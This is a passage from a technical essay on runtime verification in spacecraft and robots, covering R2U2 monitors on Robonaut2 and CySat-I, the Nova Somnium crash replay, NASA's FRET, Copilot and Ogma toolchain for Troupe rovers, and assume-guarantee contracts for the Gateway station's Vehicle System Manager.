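|---|---|---|---|
| heater on | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| not heater on | 0 | 0 | 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 |
| warm | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| eventually[0,2] warm | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| or | 0 | 2 | 1 |
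| always[0,5] | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The whole rule needs eight slots. "Not heater on" needs three because R2U2 may have to hold its verdict for two seconds until the verdict for "eventually" arrives, and two more "not heater on" verdicts arrive in that time. R2U2 merges neighbouring verdicts that are equal, so the queue is often shorter, but engineers have to reserve space for the worst case.

A longer deadline requires more queue slots. If the tank had ten minutes to warm up instead of two seconds, "not heater on" would need 601 slots, and the total would rise from 8 to 606. An "eventually" without a deadline would need a queue of unlimited length.

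### Two faults that looked alike in Robonaut2's knee

Robonaut2 is a humanoid robot that NASA sent to the International Space Station to work alongside astronauts. Its leg joints contain springs, and the control system limits the robot's force by measuring how far each spring twists. The knee has two absolute position sensors, one for the motor and one for the joint. An encoder also measures the motor's rotation relative to its position at startup.

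On the station, the position sensors occasionally started up with an error of about 2.1 radians (120 degrees). The control system treated this as an enormous load on the spring, even though the reading was well beyond the joint's physical stop. The system then froze the robot in a confined space until an operator in Houston had worked out the cause. Freezing makes sense if the joint is under a dangerous load, but a faulty sensor needs a different response. Kempa and colleagues warn that choosing the wrong response could be disastrous.

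NASA would not send up another computer to run a monitor, so the only room for one was on a chip next to the robot's knee. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits engineers can rearrange by loading new settings, and all the necessary sensor signals already passed through it. Even the smallest configuration of R2U2 didn't fit in the remaining space, so the team redesigned the observers and let formulas share common parts. On 10,000 random formulas, sharing reduced the number of observers by 27 per cent but the queue space by only 4 per cent.

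The new version only just fitted on the chip. It raised logic use from 51 to 80 per cent and the number of memory blocks in use from 2 to 27 out of 32. Kempa and colleagues regard the heavy memory use as a trade-off for being able to load a new formula without rebuilding the circuit, and they soon needed to load one.

### Debugging the specification

NASA's specialists first described the fault in words: if the two position sensors differ by more than 1 radian, the one that disagrees with the encoder by more than 0.01 radian is faulty. The team turned this into formulas based on always[0,3], so that a brief disagreement would not count as a fault. The rule amounts to a majority vote among three devices, and it depends on the encoder being right.

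Then a Robonaut2 on the ground developed the same fault, and the team ran the formulas on recordings of it. In one recording, a position sensor jumped at second 43, and the monitor correctly detected that the two position sensors disagreed. But the encoder had also jumped, to an impossible 998 radians, so the monitor could not determine which sensor was right. The specialists had assumed, without saying so in their description, that the encoder's value would stay the same during a fault. A second recording showed a recovery attempt that appeared to have worked, but the three readings were still too far apart to release the emergency stop.

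In the revised formulas, the encoder's impossible value marks the moment of the fault. The team divided the joint's range into six regions of about 1 radian each. That is half the size of the jump, so a sensor that jumps must land in a different region. For the first sensor and a given region, the monitor looks for this pattern:

(sensor 1 in the region and encoder normal) and always[1,2] (sensor 1 outside the region and encoder out of range).

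If the pattern occurs, sensor 1 is at fault. Each sensor has six such formulas. A knee that moves normally from one region to the next does not trigger them, because the encoder stays within its range. The first half of the pattern has to wait up to two steps for the second, so its queue needs 2 − 0 + 1 = 3 slots. This matches the maximum Kempa and colleagues report.

The published formulas for the second sensor appear to contain a one-letter error. They check whether sensor 2 was in the region before the fault, but then check whether *sensor 1* is outside it afterwards. If both sensors started in the same region and only sensor 1 jumped out of it, these formulas would wrongly flag sensor 2 as well. The version on the robot may well have been correct.

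Before the final test, the team used a logic solver to confirm that each formula could be false, since a formula that is always true could never flag a fault. They then played the recorded faults through the monitor on a real Robonaut2, on loan from NASA. They report that the monitor caught the fault and raised no false alarms during normal operation.

This is good evidence that the monitor ran on the real hardware and recognised the recorded fault, but weak evidence about how often false alarms would occur. The two recordings in the paper last about 65 and 40 seconds, and the team had already studied them when it revised the formulas. A monitor that raised one false alarm an hour on average would have a 97 per cent chance of raising none in two minutes. The tests also took place on the ground, not on the station.

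### Replaying the crash of Nova Somnium

A sounding rocket flies up and comes back down without entering orbit. Students at Iowa State University built one called Nova Somnium and flew it at the 2019 Spaceport America Cup, a rocketry competition. Its aerobraking system had to stay closed until the motor burned out. Hertz, Luppen and Rozier (2021) report in *Integrating Runtime Verification into a Sounding Rocket Control System* that the brakes engaged while the motor was still burning. This changed the rocket's course and led to a dangerous crash that ended a year's work by 50 students.

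The rule that the rocket broke is easy to write in MLTL, with M as the last time step of the flight:

always[0,M] (motor burning implies brakes closed).

An observer for this rule outputs "false" at the first sample in which the motor is burning and the brakes are open. Hertz and colleagues wrote specifications for faults in the braking system and designed responses to them. They chose R2U2 because it was small enough to run on the system's Arduino, a cheap microcontroller. They then ran R2U2 on the recorded flight data and concluded that it would have prevented the accident.

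The replay supports only part of that conclusion. If a rule is false at some point in the recording, a monitor with the same data would have reached the same verdict during the flight. But once the monitor had triggered a response, every later reading would have been different, so the recording can't show whether that response would have worked. The brakes would have had to close again quickly enough while the rocket was under power and air was rushing past.

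The brakes might not have closed at all, because the accident began with an actuation fault. A monitor could have blocked a wrong command from the software, but blocking commands would not have helped if the mechanism had opened by itself. A flight would also have tested whether the Arduino could run the monitor while controlling the brakes, with live sensors and a vibrating airframe.

Hertz and colleagues also designed the specifications after they knew what had gone wrong. They considered robustness against false alarms, but a single flight that ended in a crash contains little normal operation for measuring it.

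### Twenty-two rules for CySat-I

Iowa State students built CySat-I, a 10 by 10 by 30 centimetre CubeSat, to measure soil moisture from orbit. CubeSats are small satellites built to a standard format. In *Runtime Verification Triggers Real-time, Autonomous Fault Recovery on the CySat-I*, Aurandt, Jones and Rozier cite a CubeSat failure rate of about 25 per cent and attribute roughly a third of the failures to the power system. They therefore wrote 22 specifications for CySat-I's power system. They say nobody had put a runtime verification engine on a CubeSat before.

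Four of the rules show how varied they are. Each time step lasts five seconds, so 360 steps make half an hour. M is the end of the mission.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| For 30 minutes after release from the space station, only the power system and the main computer may be on. | always[0,360] (radio off and payload off and all other listed units and supply lines off) |
| After that, the radio may be on only if its 3.3-volt supply is on. | always[360,M] (radio on implies supply on) |
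| No new low-voltage event occurs. | always[0,M] (event count equals the count one step earlier) |
| No new error occurs on the data link to the power system. | always[0,M] (error count equals the count one step earlier) |

Every five seconds, a task on the main computer collects the power system's status values, passes them to R2U2 and stores any verdicts of "false". Each "false" verdict triggers a response the team chose in advance. For example, the computer resets the data link after a new error on it. The responses work like the table behind Perseverance's radio swap, but a trigger can depend on how several values relate over time, not only on whether one value crosses a limit.

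R2U2 took up about 16 kilobytes, or 0.8 per cent, of the main computer's two megabytes of program memory, while the mission software needed 180 kilobytes. Running the monitor only once every five seconds saves processor time, but a fault can then go undetected for nearly five seconds. If a supply line drops out and returns between two readings, its on/off status will look normal both times. The two rules about counts avoid this problem because a brief event still increases the count.

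Aurandt and colleagues tested the system in mock launches on the ground. They switched on the power system and the main computer, and simplified tasks for the other units started after the required half-hour wait. During and after this wait, the team used the manufacturer's control program to create faults by switching supply lines and units on or off. The satellite recovered from eight different power faults without an error. The tests also exposed a possible defect in the part of the power system's firmware that monitors low-voltage events, and the manufacturer began a closer investigation.

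### What happened to the satellite

Aurandt and colleagues expected CySat-I to launch in October 2022, but the satellite was not ready. The students handed it over in May 2024, according to Bernick's *Launchpad for the Future*, and a Cygnus cargo craft took it to the space station. SatNOGS's satellite database entry, *CYSAT-1*, dates the launch to 4 August 2024 and the release from the station to 9 October. Inside Iowa State's *A Cyclone satellite orbits Earth* (2024) gives 9 August and 8 October, and reports that early attempts to get the satellite to point its antenna at Earth failed. Iowa State University's project page says the team never established communication, even with help from amateur observers. CySat-I burned up in the atmosphere on 14 January 2025.

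The flight therefore produced no evidence about R2U2. It is unclear whether the final software included the monitor, because a largely new team took over the satellite in autumn 2022 and kept changing the code until the day they handed the satellite over.

In *The Ballad of CySat-1*, a forum post written from memory, a former team member posting as Ultimate Steve suggests several possible causes of the failure. The batteries may never have charged enough for the satellite to deploy its antenna. The surge of current during deployment may have triggered the low-voltage protection and trapped the satellite in a cycle of restarts. Or the main computer may have frozen, as it once did in testing. On the last day, the team suspected that the freeze came from the power watchdog, a task meant to restart the satellite when the battery ran low. The team had no time to find and fix the bug, so it disabled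 the watchdog.

The mock launches could not have revealed a charging problem because the test setup had no solar panels. R2U2 ran as a task on the main computer, so it would have stopped if that computer had frozen in orbit. Robonaut2's monitor has its own circuits, separate from the microcontroller that runs the joint's control software. Such a monitor can keep running when the software stops, but it still depends on the same power supply.

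### What a verdict told the engineers

On Robonaut2, the engineers had worked out what a fault in each sensor would look like and written a separate set of formulas for each sensor, so the verdict showed which one was faulty. This works as long as nothing else produces the same pattern. The verdict did not show why the sensor had started up wrongly, but the robot could choose a response without that information.

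For Nova Somnium, a verdict of "false" would have shown that the brakes were open too early, but not whether the cause was the software, the wiring or the mechanism. The right response depended on the cause, and the replay does not settle what that response was.

A violation of one of CySat-I's rules could also have several explanations. If the radio is on and its supply appears to be off, the supply may have failed, the computer may have switched the radio on too soon, or the status value may be wrong. In the case of the firmware defect, a rule about low voltage led the engineers to a possible error in the code that monitors low voltage, but they had to trace the problem there themselves because the verdict alone could not identify that code.

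Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues argue in *Diagnosis of Runtime Property Violations* that identifying the cause of a violation is essential for recovery. Model-based diagnosis, the approach Livingstone used, starts from any difference between observed and normal behaviour, and they say it is not designed to explain why a particular property failed.

R2U2 can partly diagnose a fault by feeding its verdicts into a Bayesian network, which calculates how likely each possible cause is. Rozier and Schumann give the example of a magnetometer, a sensor for magnetic fields, with five known ways to fail. The network uses the verdicts on six temporal formulas as evidence to calculate the sensor's most likely state and the probability of that state. The Robonaut2 team did not use R2U2's Bayesian layer. Like Livingstone's model, such a network can only identify faults that someone has included. It also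 needs probabilities that engineers may have to estimate from very few failures.

### Reprogramming a monitor without rebuilding the hardware

The revision of Robonaut2's formulas shows why engineers want to change a monitor after deployment. R2U2 allows this on an FPGA because the circuit takes the formula as data. However, FPGAs are slower than chips with fixed circuits and use more power and space. The connection between an FPGA and a fast processor also limits how much a monitor can observe.

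Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL*, propose a fixed monitoring circuit that would sit on the same chip as the processor. Engineers could load new formulas through its ordinary input pins. The formulas use metric temporal logic with finite time bounds, which is very close to MLTL.

R2U2's hardware has a separate type of observer for each temporal operator, while the new design has one type of building block that can act as any of them. Each block keeps a queue with one entry per recent time step, and every entry starts as "maybe". Suppose engineers program a block for "eventually[0,2] warm". A warm reading sets any "maybe" entries for the current second and the previous two to "true", because the tank has warmed up in time for all three. A cold reading sets only the entry from two seconds ago to "false", if it is still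 "maybe", because its deadline has just passed. For "always[0,2] warm" the roles are reversed, so a cold reading sets all three entries to "false" and a warm one sets only the oldest to "true". Engineers switch between the two operators by changing only the numbers that determine which entries each reading affects. The "until" operator takes up to three blocks.

In a simulated chip design, a monitor with 16 propositions, 16 operators and time bounds of up to 256 steps would occupy 0.55 square millimetres and process 1.25 billion samples a second.

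At full speed, 256 steps last about a fifth of a microsecond, which suits rules about individual processor instructions. With one sample a second, they last just over four minutes, so the ten-minute heater deadline would not fit into a single operator. The design also releases a verdict only when its entry reaches the end of the queue, even if an earlier reading has already settled it. This delay hardly matters at full speed, but for a rule that covers four minutes of readings, it could hold back an alarm for most of that time. R2U2 would report the violation almost immediately.

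The number of blocks is also fixed once the chip is made. Robonaut2's revised specification has 12 formulas, each with an "always" and at least one "and", so it needs more than 16 operators. Hebballi and colleagues can generate larger versions of the circuit, but engineers would have to choose the size before manufacture, when they may not yet know which faults they will need to distinguish.

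## NASA's Troupe rovers: from an English requirement to a trusted monitor

On Robonaut2, engineers wrote the monitor's formulas by hand and later had to revise them. Troupe, a project at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried a more systematic method. The project is developing a fleet of rovers that each map a different part of unknown terrain and share their maps with one another. Its engineers began with a hazard, wrote requirements in a restricted form of English and used software to generate the monitors. *Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems through Ground Control Software*, by Sljivo, Mavridou and colleagues, describes the method and a test with one rover.

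### From a hazard to a rule

If a rover's estimate of its own position is wrong, it may hit an obstacle, or stay still until the estimate is reliable enough. The position readings are noisy, so each rover uses a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines successive readings into a better estimate. A few very large errors can distort its estimate. Some of the bad readings the engineers had seen exceed a fixed limit and are easy to discard. Others look plausible by themselves but do not fit the rover's speed, heading and pattern of movement.

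The engineers recorded this reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will work as intended in a particular mission and environment. For each hazard, their tool AdvoCATE draws a "bow-tie" diagram with causes on the left, consequences on the right and protective measures between them. In this case, the hazard is a wrong position, the filter protects against noise, and further checks, each with its own requirements, protect the filter.

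One requirement concerns LOCIO, the program that works out the rover's position. The position has a quality factor of critical, low or good. A monitor must raise a flag if the quality stays critical for more than a second.

An engineer can find out why this rule exists by following the links from the rule to the filter it protects, and then to the collision it should help prevent. The assurance case also includes the engineers' initial estimate that the checks would stop 99 per cent of large errors from reaching the filter. That estimate has to be justified, and the engineers wanted monitors on the rover to supply data for revising such estimates during operation.

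### Writing the rule in FRET

Ordinary English is too ambiguous for software to translate reliably, and many engineers find formulas hard to read. FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool from NASA Ames, accepts sentences made up of six fields. The quality rule looks like this:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| scope | (empty) | the rule applies during the whole run |
| condition | whenever pos_qf_critical | every time the quality is critical |
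| component | LOCIO | the part of the system that must comply |
| shall | shall | a fixed keyword |
| timing | within 1 seconds | the deadline |
| response | satisfy pos_qf_low | the quality must be low |

FRET translates the sentence into temporal logic. With one sample a second and M as the last time step, the rule in MLTL is

always[0,M] (critical implies eventually[0,1] low).

FRET also produces a past-time version, which suits a monitor because it refers only to samples that have already arrived. At each second, it requires that if the quality was critical one second ago, it was low then or is low now.

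Engineers can test their understanding of a rule in FRET's simulator, where they switch signals on and off and see when the rule fails. Writing the rules can take much of the effort. *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025) reviews four projects, including one on a robot that grasps objects autonomously. The robot's developers had built it without formalising detailed requirements. The reviewers wrote these requirements in FRET and generated monitors, which detected violations while the robot's software ran.

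### From the formula to C code

Copilot, a monitoring language that NASA began funding in 2008, describes a monitor as a set of streams. A stream is a sequence with one value per time step. Leaving out type declarations, a Copilot program for the quality rule could look like this:

```
critical = extern "pos_qf_critical" Nothing
low      = extern "pos_qf_low" Nothing
waiting  = [False] ++ (critical && not low)

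spec = trigger "quality_alarm" (waiting && not low) []
```

The first two lines read signals from the rover. The third delays a stream by one step by putting "false" in front of it, so "waiting" is true if the quality was critical, and not low, one second ago. The last line calls an alarm function if the quality is still not low.

Copilot's compiler turns such a program into C, the language of most flight software. In simplified form, the result would be:

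```
static bool waiting[1] = {false};

void step(void) {
  if (waiting[0] && !pos_qf_low) quality_alarm();
  waiting[0] = pos_qf_critical && !pos_qf_low;
}
```

The rover's software calls "step" once a second. An endless stream has become a single stored value, because the rule never looks back further than one second. Here is what the monitor does with five samples:

| Second | Quality | Critical | Low | Waiting | Alarm |
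|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | good | no | no | no | no |
| 1 | critical | yes | no | no | no |
| 2 | low | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | critical | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | good | no | no | yes | yes |

The alarm at second 4 is probably not what the engineers wanted. The English requirement called for a flag only if the quality *remained* critical, but here the quality had recovered completely. The alarm occurred because the quality had skipped the "low" level that the rule requires. The problem disappears if the engineers defined pos_qf_low to mean "low or better", but neither the formula nor the C code shows whether they did.

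In the Troupe test, R2U2 ran the quality rule, while Copilot ran a rule that flags invalid changes in position. The engineers had written both rules in FRET.

### Connecting the monitor to the rover

The monitor still needs data from Troupe's software, which runs on NASA's core Flight System (cFS). In cFS, separate programs exchange messages over a shared software bus. In the early years of Copilot, researchers hand-wrote much of the code connecting each monitor to other software. Goodloe, Scott and Perez warn in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that a mistake in this code could make the whole mission fail.

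A NASA tool called Ogma now generates the code. It needs a list of what to monitor, which can come from FRET, and a table showing which cFS message carries each named signal. From these it produces a complete cFS program that subscribes to the necessary messages, runs the Copilot monitor and publishes the results. Another program sends the results to the ground.

NASA has kept extending both tools. Ogma 1.6.0 supports cFS, the robotics framework ROS 2 and F Prime, the software framework used on the Mars helicopter Ingenuity (Perez, 2025). In the announcement of Copilot 4.6, issued before a release due in January 2026, Ivan encourages people to write whole control programs for rovers and drones in Copilot. A mistake in such a program could steer the vehicle wrongly instead of merely raising a false alarm.

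Ogma leaves the user to decide what to do after an alarm, according to the *Ogma* page in the documentation for Space ROS, a version of ROS meant for space.

### What the test on a table showed

Sljivo and colleagues left one rover on a table for a minute, then moved it around the table, took it off and put it back, and later moved it away again quickly. The Copilot monitor counted violations when the position and speed readings became unreasonable. R2U2 reported no violation of the quality rule except during startup.

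The quality factor never fell to "low" after startup, even though some position readings were impossible. The quality rule would therefore have missed those errors, and the engineers needed the other rule to catch them. The test also gave little evidence about how well the quality rule works, because nothing triggered it during the movements.

Such a test also could not support the figure of 99 per cent. If the checks caught all of about 300 independent large errors, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that the true detection rate was at least 99 per cent. They would also need a separate, accurate record of the rover's position, because the monitor counts only the errors it detects. A low count could mean that there were few errors or that the monitor missed many.

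Engineers could watch the results live on the ground control screen. Feeding them back into the assurance case automatically was still future work.

### Proving that the C code matches its source

If the assurance case relies on a monitor, someone has to check the monitor too. Copilot's developers divide this work into validation, which means checking that the Copilot program expresses what the engineers intended, and verification, which means checking that the C code does what the Copilot program specifies.

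In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026) describe CopilotVerifier, a verification tool that produces a new proof for each monitor after compilation, rather than proving that the compiler is always right. This approach takes much less work, and the team built the tool in just under a year.

Their main example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures. If the average is below 18 °C it calls a function named "heaton", and above 21 °C it calls "heatoff". The Copilot program treats the temperatures as an endless stream. The C program keeps five numbers in an array and overwrites the oldest at each step. The proof has three parts:

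1. At the start, both programs hold the same five values, all 19.5 °C.
2. If the five values match at any step, they still match one step later, whatever the next temperature reading is.
3. At each step, both programs call the same functions with the same values.

Together these prove that the two programs behave alike for as long as they run, a step-by-step match called a bisimulation. CopilotVerifier breaks the proof into small goals and passes them to an automatic logic solver. The thermostat proof has five goals for the start and 44 for the step. Of those 44, ten compare stored values, 30 check that the C code never reads or writes outside its array, and four compare the function calls.

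Running the tool on Copilot's test examples exposed several bugs in Copilot, which the developers have since fixed. One concerned "signum", which gives the sign of a number. The Copilot language defines the signum of zero as 0, but the generated C code returned 1. A monitor that used this function to detect whether a rover was moving could have treated a parked rover as moving forward.

CopilotVerifier uses the compiler Clang to turn the C code into a lower-level form, then analyses that form with a mathematical model of its instructions. An error in Clang or the model could invalidate the proof. The tool also runs Clang with optimisations turned off, so if engineers turn them on for the flight version, they have to trust that Clang optimises correctly. For calculations with decimal fractions, CopilotVerifier normally checks only that both programs perform the same operations in the same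 order, not whether rounding errors make the answer misleading. It also assumes that the functions a monitor calls, such as "quality_alarm", do not overwrite the monitor's memory.

These monitors have flown on drones but not on spacecraft. A team at NASA's Langley Research Center used them to warn of dangerous mode changes, such as a switch to autopilot without a GPS signal. To justify flying them, the engineers supplied the proof from CopilotVerifier. They used randomised tests and measurements to support the claims that the monitors would not crash or use too much time or memory.

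The people who approve flight software also have to understand the proof. Goodloe and colleagues want "an explanation of why it is correct" as well as the proof itself. CopilotVerifier can therefore print each goal with an English description, which engineers can place in an assurance case under the claim it supports. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that they still have to work out with auditors what form of evidence would be convincing.

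### Proofs about the logic itself

The translation from FRET's English into logic could also contain errors. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) reports that NASA had tested the translation systematically on traces up to a certain length and was working on a proof. Kosaian and colleagues later cite a completed proof for what is apparently the same translation, from structured English into metric temporal logic.

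Kosaian and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to repair the published proofs for formula progression, an MLTL algorithm. After each sample, the algorithm rewrites the formula as a requirement on the samples still to come. For example, "eventually[0,2] warm" becomes "eventually[0,1] warm" after a cold sample and "true" after a warm one.

The original paper on the algorithm claimed that a trace satisfies a formula exactly when progression reduces the formula to "true", and that the trace still satisfies the formula after more samples arrive. Both claims can fail if the trace is too short. Take the rule "not eventually[0,1] warm", which requires two cold samples in a row. After one cold sample, the trace already satisfies the rule under the MLTL definition, because it contains no warm sample. But progression leaves "not eventually[0,0] warm" rather than "true", and if the next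 sample is warm, the trace no longer satisfies the rule. A monitor that relies on the published claims could therefore give a final verdict one sample too early.

The corrected theorem requires the trace to be at least as long as the formula's "computation length", the number of samples that can affect its truth. The cold-sample rule has a computation length of two. The original proof of the first claim took six lines, while the Isabelle version took about 1,000, including the necessary facts about computation length.

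Engineers can check what an MLTL formula means with WEST, a tool that converts the formula into a list of patterns for the traces that satisfy it and can also show traces that violate it. In *Formally Verifying a Transformation from MLTL Formulas to Regular Expressions*, Wang, Kosaian and Rozier (2025) proved the underlying algorithm correct in about 7,400 lines of Isabelle. They had Isabelle generate a program from the proved algorithm and used that program to test the existing, hand-written versions of WEST.

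WEST writes each sample as a row of digits, with 1 for true, 0 for false and S for either. If the first digit stands for "critical" and the second for "low", only traces that fit the pattern 10,S0 violate Troupe's quality rule over one deadline. The pattern includes 10,10, in which the quality stays critical, and 10,00, in which it is neither critical nor low after one second. An engineer who saw 10,00 would probably notice that the rule treats a full recovery as a failure.

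These proofs cover formula progression and WEST's algorithm, but not the code that R2U2 runs on a rover, which evaluates formulas with its own observers.

### Between the sensor and the formula

All these proofs take the definition of "critical" as given. On the rover, a quality factor is a number, and engineers choose the thresholds that divide it into levels. If they set the threshold for "critical" too low, the monitor will miss poor readings even though it evaluates the formula correctly.

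The names in a requirement also have to refer to the right signals. Dutle and colleagues point out that FRET lets engineers use any variable names, so someone has to match each name to an actual signal in the vehicle. Ogma's table of messages provides this link. If an engineer enters the wrong sensor's quality factor there, Ogma will connect a correct monitor to the wrong data. CopilotVerifier would not detect the mistake because its proof holds for whatever values arrive.

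The quality monitor above measures one second only if the rover's software calls it once a second. At ten calls a second, it would allow the quality only a tenth of a second to recover. Ogma's programs run the monitor whenever new data arrives, so they may not run it if the position messages stop. To detect such a stoppage, engineers need another monitor with its own clock. R2U2 ran once a second on Troupe whether or not new data had arrived, and Sljivo and colleagues suggest using it to check how often LOCIO publishes its messages.

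## The Gateway lunar station: contracts between the parts of a self-managing habitat

CopilotVerifier's proofs don't cover the programs that supply a monitor's data, and this gap matters more when several organisations build parts that depend on one another. NASA and its partners faced that problem on Gateway, a small space station that would have orbited the Moon. For each part, engineers wrote a contract stating what they assumed about the other parts and what that part had to deliver if those assumptions held. NASA paused Gateway in March 2026 before launching any of it, so the evidence for the design comes from models and simulations.

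### Running an empty station

Crews would have visited Gateway only occasionally. Badger, Strawser and Claunch, in *A Distributed Hierarchical Framework for Autonomous Spacecraft Control*, expected it to be empty for 11 months a year, and sometimes for up to three years at a stretch. NASA therefore designed a program called the Vehicle System Manager (VSM) to run the station. *Trustworthy Autonomy for Gateway Vehicle System Manager* (2023) lists its four functions:

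- mission management, which includes carrying out a timeline of tasks;
- resource management, such as sharing out power;
- fault management;
- vehicle control and operation.

The VSM would act by itself when nobody was aboard and the ground did little monitoring, but would only give advice when a crew was aboard and monitoring was full. Badger and colleagues describe an "autonomy dial" that affects only the software that issues commands. The software that analyses data, makes plans and describes the station's state runs at every setting, so a crew that took over would already have that information.

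NASA planned to introduce these abilities in stages. *Gateway Autonomy for Enabling Deep Space Exploration* (Anderson and Badger, 2024) describes a first version that would concentrate on faults, with just enough planning to support that. The final version would run the station for up to 21 days without help from the ground, even if something failed.

The VSM sits at the top of a hierarchy. Each module has its own manager, which oversees controllers for subsystems such as power and life support. A controller handles the problems it can and passes the rest up.

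Badger and colleagues give the example of a circuit that trips and cuts power to the instrument that monitors the cabin air. The power controller detects the trip, but the life-support controller detects only that the instrument has stopped, which could mean that it is broken or has lost power. The two controllers can't exchange data directly, only through the manager above them. That manager receives both reports, signals the life-support controller to wait and lets the power controller restore the circuit. If a faulty payload caused the overload, the circuit will trip again, so the manager has to switch off the payload first. If the problem lies in power generation, which is in another module, the manager passes it up to the VSM.

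This arrangement keeps each controller's model small. The drawback is that the life-support controller can't explain its own alarm without help from above.

Badger and colleagues simulated the overload while an Orion spacecraft approached to dock. A flight rule required the approach to pause if the cabin air was unacceptable. The VSM paused it, had the payload switched off, and resumed the approach once the air monitor had recovered. In a second simulation, a slow coolant leak made the cabin more humid. The system raised the temperature in response, and the extra heater load could then expose a weak battery during an eclipse. Both simulations worked as expected, but the engineers had chosen the faults themselves.

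### A contract for 3 kilowatts

An assume-guarantee contract is a pair of statements about a component. The assumption describes how the component's surroundings should behave, and the guarantee describes what the component must do as long as the assumption holds.

Suppose the VSM allocates 3 kilowatts to the habitat module. The contracts might look like this, with invented figures:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
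|---|---|---|
| Power module | The habitat draws at most 3 kW. | The habitat's supply is on. |
| Habitat | Its supply is on. | It draws at most 3 kW and its air fans are running. |

A monitor could check both contracts once a second. In *Improving Usability and Trust in Real-Time Verification*, Kempa, Johannsen and Rozier describe a version of R2U2 that gives one of three verdicts on a contract. It returns "true" if the assumption and the guarantee both hold, "false" if only the assumption holds, and "inactive" if the assumption does not hold.

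| Situation | Supply | Draw | Fans | Power module's contract | Habitat's contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | on | 2.5 kW | running | true | true |
| The fans fail | on | 2.2 kW | stopped | true | false |
| The supply fails | off | 0 kW | stopped | false | inactive |
| A payload in the habitat draws too much | on | 4.0 kW | running | inactive | false |
| One second later, a breaker has cut the supply | off | 0 kW | stopped | false | inactive |

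An ordinary alarm on the fans would be the same whether the fans or the power supply had failed, but the contracts distinguish the two cases. If the habitat's assumption holds but its guarantee fails, engineers should look inside the habitat. If its assumption fails, they should look at the component that was supposed to make it true, here the power module. In a longer chain, they can trace failed assumptions from one component to the next until they reach one whose assumptions held but whose guarantee failed.

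The "inactive" verdict prevents a misleading result. If a monitor treated the contract as the single formula "supply on implies fans running and draw at most 3 kW", the formula would be true whenever the supply was off, even though the fans had stopped.

The last row of the table shows how a contract can point to the wrong component. Its readings and verdicts are identical to those for a failed supply, although the breaker worked correctly. To find the real cause, someone has to go back to the first "false" verdict, one second earlier, which points to the habitat. Engineers could also make the power module's contract inactive in the last row by changing its assumption to "the habitat has drawn at most 3 kW since the breaker last closed".

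Contracts can also mislead if an assumption is missing. If the fans need coolant from another module and the contract doesn't mention it, a coolant failure will look like a fault in the habitat. Even a complete contract identifies only the faulty component, not what has failed inside it.

An "inactive" verdict is sometimes normal. Kempa and colleagues give the example of a resource that only one task may use at a time. The contract is inactive whenever the resource is idle. In the power example, however, the habitat should always have a supply, so the monitor needs to raise a separate alarm when the contract's assumption is broken.

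Before the VSM, Badger and colleagues built a software framework that checks assumptions and guarantees separately and lets engineers attach a different response to each. If incoming data breaks an assumption, the component can stop and report where the problem began, or switch to a reduced mode that keeps its safety guarantees but gives up some performance. If a component's output breaks a guarantee, the component can try to correct the output before sending it on. The team found these checks useful even during development, because they quickly exposed errors as the components were integrated.

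### Contracts before launch and in flight

Several partners were building Gateway's modules, and for most of the project the VSM team could test only against rough stand-ins for the other modules' managers. Dabney, Rajagopal and Badger explain in *Adding a Verification View for Autonomous Real-Time Architecture* how contracts reduce the risk of surprises when the real parts are integrated. The VSM team checks its software against what each module guarantees, while the module's builders check that the module meets those guarantees. Engineers also break large contracts into smaller ones for individual components.

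For these development contracts, the team used TLA+, a mathematical language that describes a system as states and steps, and PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary code that translates into TLA+. A model checker called TLC then searched the models for violations. Dabney and colleagues were particularly concerned about deadlocks and race conditions, in which the result depends on which process acts first. Ordinary tests often miss such errors, as the Remote Agent team had learned. TLC can also check guarantees without a deadline, such as "every request for power eventually gets an answer".

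Aboard the station, R2U2 would have checked a separate set of runtime contracts, whose guarantees were written in MLTL and so had deadlines. Another program would have passed telemetry to R2U2 and responded to its verdicts.

A runtime violation can reveal a mistake in the earlier analysis. Suppose TLC finds that every power request gets an answer, but in flight a request goes unanswered past its deadline. The module's real code may differ from the model, or the answer may take longer than the engineers allowed.

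*Application of Formal Methods to Design and Verification of Autonomous Space Systems* (Badger, 2026) describes a further plan to use model checking during the station's operation to help people understand how the station would respond to their commands.

Dabney and colleagues considered Copilot and the monitoring language LOLA as well as R2U2. They wanted more than the usual checks on current readings, which they say often cause trouble in operation. On SpaceX's first operational crew launch, in November 2020, three sensors on propellant heaters gave readings outside their limits. The heaters were fine, but the limits were too strict. But a temporal formula with the same limits could have raised the same false alarm, so the incident is a better argument for choosing limits carefully than for using temporal logic.

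Kempa and colleagues also had to make R2U2 suitable for flight software. In the older version, the contract for the shared resource needed three formulas with variables named a0 to a3, and four time steps produced 12 lines of output. The newer version produces four lines, each with the contract's name and a verdict. The names do not slow the monitor in flight because the flight version leaves them out.

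At the time of the team's paper, 66 unit tests ran 98.1 per cent of R2U2's 577 executable lines of code. Another set of tests compared R2U2's output with that of a simpler, slower program on more than 2,000 combinations of formulas and inputs. Both sets of tests provide evidence about the C code, which the proofs about MLTL do not cover.

### Testing a timeline with random delays

A VSM that works perfectly can still carry out a bad timeline. People on the ground would have written each timeline, checked it and sent it to the station. Some tasks in a timeline are a single action at a fixed time. Others branch, wait for events or run alongside other tasks, and their durations are uncertain. In March 2026, Dabney, Whitzer and colleagues presented a tool that looks for problems in a timeline before the VSM receives it.

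They first considered model checking with TLA+ and PlusCal, because it would cover every state of the model. But they would have needed another tool to turn each timeline into a state machine, and a complex timeline could have too many states to search. They also considered running timelines on the flight software's test facility, which is very realistic but runs at real time or only a little faster. At real time, a thousand runs of a 21-day timeline would take more than 57 years.

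The team therefore chose discrete-event simulation, along with a few runs on the test facility. This kind of simulation jumps from one event to the next, so a long period without events takes no longer to simulate than a short one.

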